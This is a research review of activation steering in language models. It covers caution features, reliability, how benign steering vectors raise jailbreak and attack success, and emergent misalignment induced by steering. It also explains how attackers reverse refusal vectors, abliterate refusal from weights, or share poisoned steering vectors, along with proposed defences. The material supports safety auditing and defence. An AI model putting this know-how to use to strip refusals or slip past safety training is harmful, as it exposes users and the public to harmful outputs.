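The 12 points and the earlier rise of 46 points aren't directly comparable, because the published steering edits every token from the name to the end of the prompt, while this test edits only the last token of the name. Using natural values at all those tokens together might have a larger effect, but this test didn't measure that.

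A companion feature for known names failed a similar test. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it used a rare one such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the information was present at that token but this feature didn't carry it.

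Tests like these could come out negative because natural values are too small to change anything. To check, Che and Li built a refusal direction from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting the projection onto this direction to its average for refused prompts raised refusal by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so a natural value at one token can have a large effect. The comparison slightly disadvantages the unfamiliar-name feature, though, because that feature was edited earlier in the prompt, at the name, while the refusal edit was made at the last token, just before the reply begins.

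### Enough but not needed, or needed but not enough

The table shows how much of the natural contrast each test accounted for. The last row is a check on the method, using 147 features that help a very small model choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
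| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb-form features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The unknown-name feature transferred only 12% of the natural difference in abstention. The sample was small, and the interval runs from −10% to 34%, so the feature accounts for at most about a third of the difference at that token, and possibly none. Its values on known and unknown names differ by less than 5 units on average, whereas the published steering adds about 113, roughly 25 times as much.

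The difference-in-means directions in Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns. In Llama, installing the unknown-name value almost produced the usual abstention rate, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value eliminated more than half of the contrast, but installing it produced only about a quarter. At this layer and token, the Llama direction would therefore be better suited to increasing abstention, and the Gemma direction to reducing it.

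A small effect from removing a direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Che and Li reduced refusal by 6 points when they removed their refusal direction at one layer and token, and by 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token. Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit also acted throughout the model, which may be why it greatly reduced abstention while removal at one token didn't.

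There is more than one way to set a feature to its natural value. For the verb-form features, Che and Li compared two methods. The first added the features' directions in proportion to the desired change, and the second searched for an edit that would make the autoencoder's feature values exactly match the requested ones. The second method matched the requested values far more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's output, so a closer match in the autoencoder doesn't guarantee a more natural activation.

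An effect can also be too large. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied directions that researchers train to change a model's answer when they copy part of an activation from one prompt to another. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the value along one trained direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 10 units and one part moves it by 30, the rest must move it back by 20. Training had picked out one part without the opposing part that normally offsets it. When they changed the training goal to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. Their experiments copied values rather than adding a fixed vector, but any steering vector trained for maximum effect may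 have the same problem.

### Directions that steer backwards

Some directions are associated with a behaviour but don't control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and people. A difference-in-means direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding it made the model invent more answers. A direction built from cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Turning that direction 15 degrees towards one for refusal made the model refuse 73% and 60% of the questions in two new sets with false premises, while it wrongly refused 1.8% of real questions.

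In the same model, Che and Li's difference in means changed abstention as expected. They measured it at the name, while Galeone and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, so whether a direction raises or lowers abstention may depend on where it is measured.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found that such reversals can be consistent. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some attention heads had vectors that identified a concept well but suppressed it when added. Torop and colleagues could often spot these vectors before the model wrote anything, because later heads responded as if the concept were absent. Flipping the sign of the suspect vectors improved Li and colleagues' 2023 steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. A builder can avoid the worst of this problem by testing both signs on actual behaviour.

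### Reliability from one input to the next

A steering vector that works on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). On several sets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

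When the instructions in the prompt were changed, the vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a problem for operators, who steer to get behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* tests whether steering success can be predicted in advance. It covers 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 prompts and 150 concepts, including asking a clarifying question and giving an explicit warning. A judge model labelled each reply as missing the concept, showing it coherently, or no longer answering the prompt coherently. Only 11% to 23% of replies showed the concept coherently, depending on the model and method. These rates include steering strengths that were far too weak or too strong,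 so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the best range of strengths differed widely between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts.

The researchers then trained a predictor of whether steering would succeed, be too weak, or make the reply incoherent. It uses the first few tokens of each reply and compares the activations on those tokens with and without steering. On concepts it hadn't been trained on, its macro-F1 was about 0.7. This score weights the three outcomes equally and is 1 for perfect prediction. The predictor correctly classified 87% to 93% of the incoherent replies, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as steering that was too weak.

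Such a predictor is most useful for choosing a steering strength. For difference-in-means vectors, trying up to 20 strengths in the predictor's order found a working one about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% as much text generation. An operator can't use it to judge whether caution is appropriate, because a clarifying question counts as a success even when the prompt was clear.

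Builders can also screen vectors before steering with them, by checking how well separated the two sets of activations behind each vector are. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors with better separation tend to steer better, but adds that this is only a correlation. Poor separation is a reason to reject a vector, but the backwards directions show that good separation isn't enough to approve one.

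### What strong steering does to text

Multiple-choice tests can't show how steering affects a long reply. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They added the difference between the mean activations for two sets of examples without rescaling it, so a strength of 1 shifts an activation by the full difference. Steering changed the summaries' sentiment, topic and reading level, but quality dropped sharply at strengths above 2.

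As the steering got stronger, the summaries got worse in two stages. At first they contained invented facts that suited the steering, such as good news that wasn't in the article when the models were steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths they repeated words linked to the direction. The first stage is more dangerous because the summaries still read well, and Braun and colleagues warn that automatic scores can miss subtle inventions. They didn't test steering towards caution, but a medicines tool steered strongly that way might also invent a side effect.

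Strong steering did less damage to larger models. Combining moderate steering with a matching instruction gave the best balance of control and quality. Braun and colleagues also tried leaving a token alone if its activation was already past the average of the positive examples. This kept activations closer to their natural range and did less damage, but it weakened control. Another way to stay in that range, described in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), is to move activations along the curve that natural ones follow instead of in a straight line.

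### What a buyer or auditor should ask for

Someone who buys a model with a caution setting usually can't inspect its activations, but can ask the builder for the results of these tests:

- **Natural range.** How far does the chosen strength push the activation beyond its values on ordinary prompts, and how much of the effect remains at a natural value? A natural value isn't a complete safeguard, since even then the activation as a whole may match no real prompt.
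- **Whole-activation copy.** How does the effect compare with copying the entire activation from a cautious prompt? A much smaller effect suggests that the direction misses most of what matters, and a larger one suggests that the method has inflated it.
- **Both directions.** What happens when the builder adds the vector, subtracts it, and removes it both at one place and throughout the model?
- **Individual inputs.** What share of inputs moved the wrong way, and does that share change when the answer options swap places?
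- **New conditions.** Does the setting still work with the buyer's own instructions, with longer conversations and after each model update?
- **Full replies.** Has a person checked complete replies at the chosen strength for invented facts?

A builder who claims to have removed a behaviour should also show that it stays removed. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), researchers could often restore suppressed behaviour while the suppressed features stayed close to their suppressed values.

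### Whether an operator needs the mechanism

Many operators would reply that they need a setting that works and don't care how it works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers judge methods by measured results on test tasks, and try simple ones such as prompting and steering before designing anything more complex. By that standard, a feature that raises abstention from 33% to 79% is useful even if the model never relies on it.

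Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations for that success that would not hold in use. They cite steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

How much this matters depends on what the operator can check. In a brainstorming tool, a bad reply does little harm and staff can adjust the steering strength the same day, so results on real prompts may be enough. A medicines tool will get questions that nobody tested, and a patient may not notice when the steering fails. Evidence that the model uses the direction is a reason to expect the steering to work on those questions too, although Che and Li stress that their scores apply only to the layer, tokens and kind of edit they tested.

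## Measuring the side effects on safety

Even a vector that the model really uses can change behaviour its builder did not intend to change. In a deployed model, the most important of these side effects are changes in how it handles harmful requests. An operator who has adjusted only the model's tone or format has little reason to check for them.

### Vectors built from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) took the position of a developer who wants a more useful product and does not intend to weaken its safety. They built two vectors from harmless prompts. The compliance vector, meant to reduce needless refusals, contrasts willing and refusing replies to the same 100 everyday instructions. The format vector contrasts 400 requests with and without an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

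Both vectors did what the developer would want, though with only 100 test prompts for each measure, the smaller changes could be chance:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, with the compliance vector | Valid JSON replies, with the format vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

Xiong and colleagues then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. With the compliance vector, Llama 3 8B's attack success rate rose from 2% to 38.5%. The format vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack called CoP succeeded against Llama 2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the format vector. Gemma 7B, which had gained most from the compliance vector, complied with 93.5% of the requests under the same attack.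 On a second collection of harmful requests, with no attack, its refusal rate fell from 85% to 53%.

The compliance vector's result isn't very surprising, since it is a refusal vector with the sign reversed. The format vector's result is more worrying because JSON has nothing to do with harm. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

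The measured damage depends on which classifier is used to identify refusals. On the second collection, the unsteered Llama 3 8B refused 25% of the requests according to one classifier and 86% according to another. The compliance vector lowered the refusal rate by 14 percentage points according to the first classifier and 56 according to the second.

### The first few words of a reply

Xiong and colleagues explain the damage by how a reply begins. The probability of a whole reply is

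P(reply) = P(first few tokens) × P(the rest, given those tokens)

Safety training seems to act mostly on how a reply opens. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, while one that opens with an offer of help or the start of a JSON object tends to continue as an answer. A vector that makes helpful or structured openings more likely therefore makes refusals less likely, whatever the request.

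This would also explain how a modest gain in helpfulness can come with a large loss of safety. Suppose a model begins its response by answering for 82% of harmless requests and 2% of harmful ones, and steering multiplies the odds of such an opening by 20 in both cases. The share of harmless requests answered rises 17 points to about 99%, and the share of harmful requests answered rises 27 points to about 29%. The gain on harmless requests is smaller because that share could rise by at most 18 points.

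To test the explanation, Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models across 125 harmful replies that another model had written. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and then stabilized. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to switch steering on only after the first few tokens and check whether the model still refused.

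As further evidence, they mapped Llama 3 8B's activations at a late layer in two dimensions. Steering with the compliance vector moved about 61% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a dividing line, and steering with the format vector moved 58%. They describe the map as illustrative, and it seems to overstate the format vector's effect, since that vector reduced the same model's refusals on the second collection by only 2 or 3 points, depending on the classifier.

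As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues tried building the vector from both willing replies to 50 harmless prompts and refusals of 50 harmful ones. In this comparison, Llama 3 8B's attack success rate was 4% without steering, 36% with the compliance vector and 5% with the mixed vector. But it isn't clear whether the mixed vector was still useful, because it cut refusals of harmless prompts only from 2% to 1%, a difference of one prompt in a hundred. Gemma 7B would have been a better test because it refused 18% of harmless prompts.

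### Why plain harmful requests are a poor test

Goyal and Daumé (2026) show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that a steered model can still refuse openly harmful requests after its resistance to disguised ones has collapsed, so testing only with open requests can miss the problem. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Their training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, which the steering vectors were meant to preserve.

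The table shows their results for difference in means, calculated from their reported baselines and changes. The disguised requests combine 100 harmful requests with 25 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

| Model | Suspicious-sounding harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
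| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised helpfulness by 8 points and lowered safety by 4 points on plain requests, a trade-off many operators would accept. On disguised requests, it lowered safety by 28 points. The other four methods that Goyal and Daumé tested, including one that removes the overlap with a direction for justified refusal, also lowered safety on disguised requests in every model.

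The likely reason is that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests much closer to those of harmless ones, as Goyal and Daumé found in Qwen2.5 7B. A vector that encourages the model to answer anything in that region will also encourage it to answer jailbroken requests. Adding known jailbreaks to the training examples might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new ones.

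### The angle to the refusal direction

If steering for JSON can weaken refusal, operators need a way to predict which vectors are risky. Li and colleagues looked for one in their March 2026 audit of six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They built difference-in-means vectors for nine traits with no obvious connection to refusal, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily), openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They then measured attack success on 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with two simple attacks, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

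Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without an attack, the changes were usually under 15 points. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordination with other AIs reduced their success.

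The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast attack success changed with steering strength:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line for each model:

slope = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction)

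For Qwen2.5 7B under prefix injection, *b*₁ was about −125. Ignoring the constant *b*₀, a vector with a cosine of −0.2 should raise attack success by about 25 points for each unit of strength, and a vector with a cosine of 0.2 should lower it by the same amount. The next table shows how much of the variation between vectors the line explained.

| Model | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
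|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

Under prefix injection, the angle explains at least 85% of the variation in the five larger models and almost none in the smallest. The relation does hold in the smallest model under the other two conditions. Each model has only nine vectors, so one or two unusual ones can change these percentages considerably.

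The angle takes little compute to check, so it is a useful early warning, but a favourable angle doesn't make a vector safe. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the fitted line would predict little effect from them. Yet *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and that steering with harmless sparse autoencoder features has a comparable effect. Some of the harm may come simply from disturbing the activations, so an audit needs the same random-vector control as a strength sweep.

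A negative slope can also hide a loss of usefulness. One of the vectors that lowered attack success, built from statements opposing LGBTQ rights, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector made the models refuse fewer harmless requests and answer more harmful ones. Both vectors seem to have changed the models' general readiness to refuse without improving their judgement of what is harmful.

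### Removing the overlap

To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each steering vector that lay along that direction and repeated the audit. In the models larger than 3 billion parameters, the average change in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5 14B under prefix injection, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The subtraction also removes part of the safety gain from vectors whose overlap with the refusal direction improves safety.

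Two of the authors returned to the problem in August. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for the direction whose removal would do most to restore refusal, instead of assuming that it was the usual refusal direction. Their search minimises

safety loss + λ₁ × (effect loss − tolerance) + λ₂ × (false-refusal loss − tolerance)

The safety loss measures how far steering lowers the probability of typical refusal words on harmful prompts. The effect loss measures how far the repaired vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts about the trait, and the false-refusal loss measures any rise in refusal words on harmless prompts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ each increase automatically while the corresponding loss exceeds its tolerance, which pushes the search to reduce that loss. When the loss is within tolerance, the weight shrinks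 and the search can prioritize reducing the safety loss.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) on plain harmful requests and under six attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate at a strength of 1.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
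| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the learned repair reduced attack success to about the unsteered level or lower. It also worked against three attacks that the search hadn't used. It was less effective for some combinations of trait and attack. In the worst combination for Llama, the attack still succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% without steering.

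The repaired vectors mostly kept their intended effect. They changed the trait about 105% as much as the original vectors did in Qwen2.5 7B and 113% as much in Llama, but only 88% as much in Qwen2.5 14B, where the figure fell to about 75% when the vector was added rather than subtracted. At positive strengths in Llama, false refusals on borderline requests were about 3 to 4 points higher than with the original vector, which left them close to the unsteered rate. Both constraints on the search were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them in one test on Llama, attack success was lowest, but false refusals rose by 50 points.

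They conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separate from the useful part. The results support a slightly weaker claim, because removing a direction can also add something. For example, removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the vector (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), whose second entry is no longer zero. The search could therefore add new safety-related content to the vector as well as delete harmful content, which may be why attack success sometimes fell below the unsteered level. The distinction matters little to an operator as long as the repaired vector passes the same tests, but each vector requires a new search.

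### Effects beyond refusal

Attack success is only one measure of safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark from 18 datasets that covers refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered three models with five methods, aiming each time to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, and then measured everything else. They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

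entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all untargeted datasets)

Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one measure rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Entanglement therefore includes improvements as side effects, and an operator has to look at the individual results to see which measures improved.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour was the most fragile and got worse by up to 76%. This explains how a steered model can look unharmed on the tests that builders run most often. In the March audit, steering also left scores on a general knowledge test mostly unchanged, while attack success changed by tens of points.

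Some side effects differed between models. Steering against hallucination shifted answers on political questions by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one kind of hallucination (contradicting the text the model was given) left the model partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements. Of two methods aimed at the other kind, unsupported claims, one reduced the first kind in Llama and the other increased it. An audit of one vector in one model is therefore weak evidence about another vector for the same purpose, or about the same method in another model.

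Siu and colleagues found two ways to limit the side effects. The first is a filter from Arditi and colleagues that rejects vectors if they noticeably change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Without it, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second is selective steering, which reduced entanglement for refusal and hallucination but worked poorly for bias, where steering was applied too often.

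### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without changing its weights. The researchers ran a normal model and its fine-tuned copy on the same 6,000 programming requests, averaged the difference in their activations, and added the result to the normal model's activations.

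| Model | Harmful replies, normal model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Normal model with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 20% |

These figures are for StrongREJECT, one of the two benchmarks in the study, and count only coherent replies. In all six models tested, the vector weakened safety more than the fine-tuning it came from. This may be partly because the researchers added three times the average difference. In one test on Qwen3.5 27B, adding the difference once produced almost no harmful replies, and the rate peaked at 37% at a strength of 2.5. It fell to zero at 5, where the text had become incoherent, so testing only the weakest and strongest settings would have missed the problem.

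The term "emergent misalignment" may overstate the steering study's findings. In the original research, models gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions but could still refuse harmful requests. The steering study counts replies to harmful requests, so its results may mostly reflect weaker refusal rather than a broad change in the model's values.

Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports caused a comparable rise, but vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not, so the content of the training data is probably the cause. The financial result matters to anyone who wants to raise a model's risk appetite, because examples of reckless advice are an obvious source for such a vector. An operator who downloads a ready-made vector may not know what data produced it, so it could have this side effect even if nobody corrupted it deliberately.

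### Steering during training

A builder can also add a vector while fine-tuning a model and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. For example, if the training data would teach the model to hallucinate, the builder adds a hallucination vector during training. Because the vector already produces that behaviour, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. When the builder removes the vector, the model should hallucinate less than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning.

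Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited this method on three models. They fine-tuned the models on data that encourages hallucination, at strengths from 0 to 3, and tested them without the vector:

| Model | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% → 4% | 77% |
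| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% → 6% | 70% |

Steering was supposed to reduce hallucination, but it reduced compliance with harmful requests far more. The hallucination score started above 96% in all three models. Most of the drop in attack success came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score had barely changed. General knowledge and coherence also stayed about the same, so someone running only the usual checks would have concluded that the method did very little.

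This side effect is welcome, but the high attack success rate without steering explains much of it. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after fine-tuning on the hallucination data and only 8% of the time after fine-tuning on data that encourages sycophancy. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal by itself, and steering prevented part of that damage. Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could also come from over-refusal.

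For sycophancy, steering had different effects on different safety benchmarks. In Qwen2.5 14B, it left attack success on HarmBench at 48% and lowered the StrongREJECT score from 67% to 61%, but raised compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest from 42% to 59%. A builder who ran only one of these benchmarks could have reported that steering made the model safer, less safe or neither. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

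### How many prompts an audit needs

Chance matters most when attack success is low, which is where a well-protected model should be. Suppose steering doubles the rate from 4% to 8%. The number of prompts that an audit needs in each condition, steered and unsteered, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, known as the power of the test, at 80%. With rates of 4% and 8%, this gives

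*n* = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 ≈ 549

An audit needs about 550 prompts per condition to reliably detect a rise in harmful replies from 4% without steering to 8% with it. With 100 prompts per condition, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. An operator who saw no significant change could easily conclude that steering was harmless even though it had doubled the rate of harmful replies.

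The formula assumes separate sets of prompts for the steered and unsteered models. Testing both on the same prompts, and counting those where the outcome changed, can require fewer prompts. In the best case, where steering adds harmful replies and never removes any, about 200 are enough. Disguising each prompt in several ways helps less than the total number of prompts suggests, because replies to versions of the same request tend to be similarly harmful or harmless. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 disguised prompts, for instance, contain only 100 different harmful requests.

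Smaller samples are enough to detect large effects. The 57-point rise in the March audit is far too large to be due to chance, even with 100 requests and a single run. Small effects from the same audit are much less certain. Xiong and colleagues' tests of two further attacks, PAIR and TAP, used only 50 requests. Steering Llama 2 7B with the compliance vector doubled PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20%, but that is a change from 5 requests to 10, which could be due to chance.

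If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a product that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month could give up to 300 harmful replies.

### Which models the audits cover

Most of these results come from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and many of the models are old. Xiong and colleagues used Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Gemma, and the March audit used two of the same models and the Qwen2.5 family. The study of emergent misalignment used the newest models, up to Qwen3.5 27B. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026), a different paper from the one on cones of refusal directions, goes up to Llama 3.3 70B, but it steers refusal deliberately and so doesn't measure side effects. None of the audits covers the leading commercial models.

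Larger models aren't necessarily safer to steer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the slope of the fitted line for prefix injection went from −125 at 7 billion parameters to −193 at 32 billion, so the same overlap with the refusal direction changed attack success more in the larger model. Newer models may have more robust safety training that offsets this, but the published audits are not enough to tell.

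The audits also don't test steering of risk appetite in gambles or of the confidence a model states, and they score written replies rather than an agent's actions. An operator who makes a purchasing agent bolder would have to test separately whether it also becomes easier to trick into making a fraudulent payment.

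## How attackers could use the same directions

Attackers would deliberately weaken safety, which the vectors in those audits did by accident. What attackers can achieve depends on their access. Someone with a model's weights can edit its activations directly. Someone who shares a steering vector can affect the products of operators who install it. Most people can influence only the text that a model reads, by typing a prompt or planting words in a document that an agent will open.

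### With the weights

Anyone can run an open-weight model, record its activations and steer it. Attackers can therefore take a vector meant to make the model more cautious and reverse its sign to make it less cautious. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a single vector, with a positive strength to steer towards refusal and a negative strength to steer towards compliance. An operator who publishes a vector for increasing refusal also gives attackers a way to reduce it.

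An attacker can make the change permanent by removing the refusal direction from the weights, a practice known as abliteration. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that this takes a single edit and that open-source tools automate it. Anyone who downloads the edited model gets one that rarely refuses, even if they know nothing about steering.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes models that learn to respond to a control during pretraining. An attacker with access to the activations can weaken this built-in control about as much as they can weaken steering added later.

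A reversed vector can be a serious threat to an open-weight model, but hosted models are much less exposed because a company runs them on its own computers and users can usually only send text. Steering a hosted model would take stolen weights, an insider or a mistake by the operator.

Nearly all the evidence of deliberate attacks concerns refusal. Kumaran and colleagues built a confidence vector to study a model, not to attack it. But the vector could cut abstention to 7%, so an attacker with the weights could presumably make a model answer questions it should skip. Risk vectors can also raise or lower a model's risk-taking, at least on the gambles used to test them. An attacker who wanted a purchasing agent to gamble with its budget would face the same problem as the operator, because a vector built on one kind of gamble often does little on another.

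Removing refusal (abliteration) can also shift other kinds of caution. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated models from two families on decisions that gave them nothing to refuse. The ordinary models made 10,800 decisions without refusing. In both families, abliteration shifted the optimism of the decisions in a consistent direction, changed the length of the justifications, and reduced the use of words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, so an attacker couldn't rely on abliteration to raise it. People who download an "uncensored" model for harmless work may not expect these changes in its judgement.

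### Making refusal harder to remove

Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that a single direction can remove most refusals because refusals are so alike. Safety training often teaches a model to begin refusals with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Each training example pushes the model's activation towards whatever makes the first word of the refusal more likely. If that word is always the same, all the examples push in much the same direction.

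Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank:

stable rank = total squared length of a set of vectors / the part of it along their strongest direction

It is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and 4 if they spread evenly over four directions. For the first words of a set of refusals, the formula simplifies to

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the commonest word)

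On seven sets of harmful prompts, the activation differences behind the refusal direction had a stable rank, a measure of how spread out they are, of only about 1 to 3. For comparison, the first words of 80 refusals would have a stable rank of 1 if they were all "I", and 16 if 16 different words each began five refusals.

To test whether variety helps, Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. To keep the copies comparable, Labunets stopped training each one when it first refused at least 60% of the questions, then ablated a single direction. The more varied the refusals, the higher the stable rank and the fewer refusals the ablation removed. A related test kept the model unchanged and varied only the harmful prompts used in the comparison, which had a slight effect on refusal.

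Varied refusals would be easy to add to safety training, but this result comes from one model with a billion parameters. Labunets didn't test an attacker who removes several directions at once, and says variety is unlikely to be a complete defence. Varied refusals would also be harder to count by searching for stock phrases, which is already unreliable.

Two later defences interfere with the attacker's measurement. One, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), adds misleading signals to a finished model so that the difference in means no longer points along the direction that matters. It doesn't require fine-tuning the original model, which suits developers who release new versions often. For a fixed total decoy size, spreading the decoy evenly over several directions gives the strongest guarantee against an attacker who removes that many directions.

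*INSEP* instead brings the activations on harmful and harmless prompts closer together along the refusal direction, so the attacker has a smaller difference to measure. The model then has to base its refusals on something the attacker can't delete by removing the estimated direction. This defence would probably also hinder legitimate operators, because they build refusal vectors from the same difference.

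*INSEP* notes that researchers had tested each earlier defence against at most one attack of this type, on at most five models. Its own comparison covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models, and separates real refusals from broken replies. Even a defence that passes such a test mainly makes an attack take more effort, because someone who has the weights can work offline for as long as they like and can also fine-tune the model.

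### Through a downloaded vector or dataset

An attacker can reach a hosted model's activations indirectly if the operator installs a steering vector that someone else made. People already share steering vectors on Hugging Face, a site for distributing models and data, and llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, can load them. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues found in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) that a corrupted steering dataset can produce a vector that works as advertised on harmless prompts but weakens the model's refusal of harmful ones. Once such a vector is in a product, the product's users can exploit the weakened refusals without special access or disguised requests.

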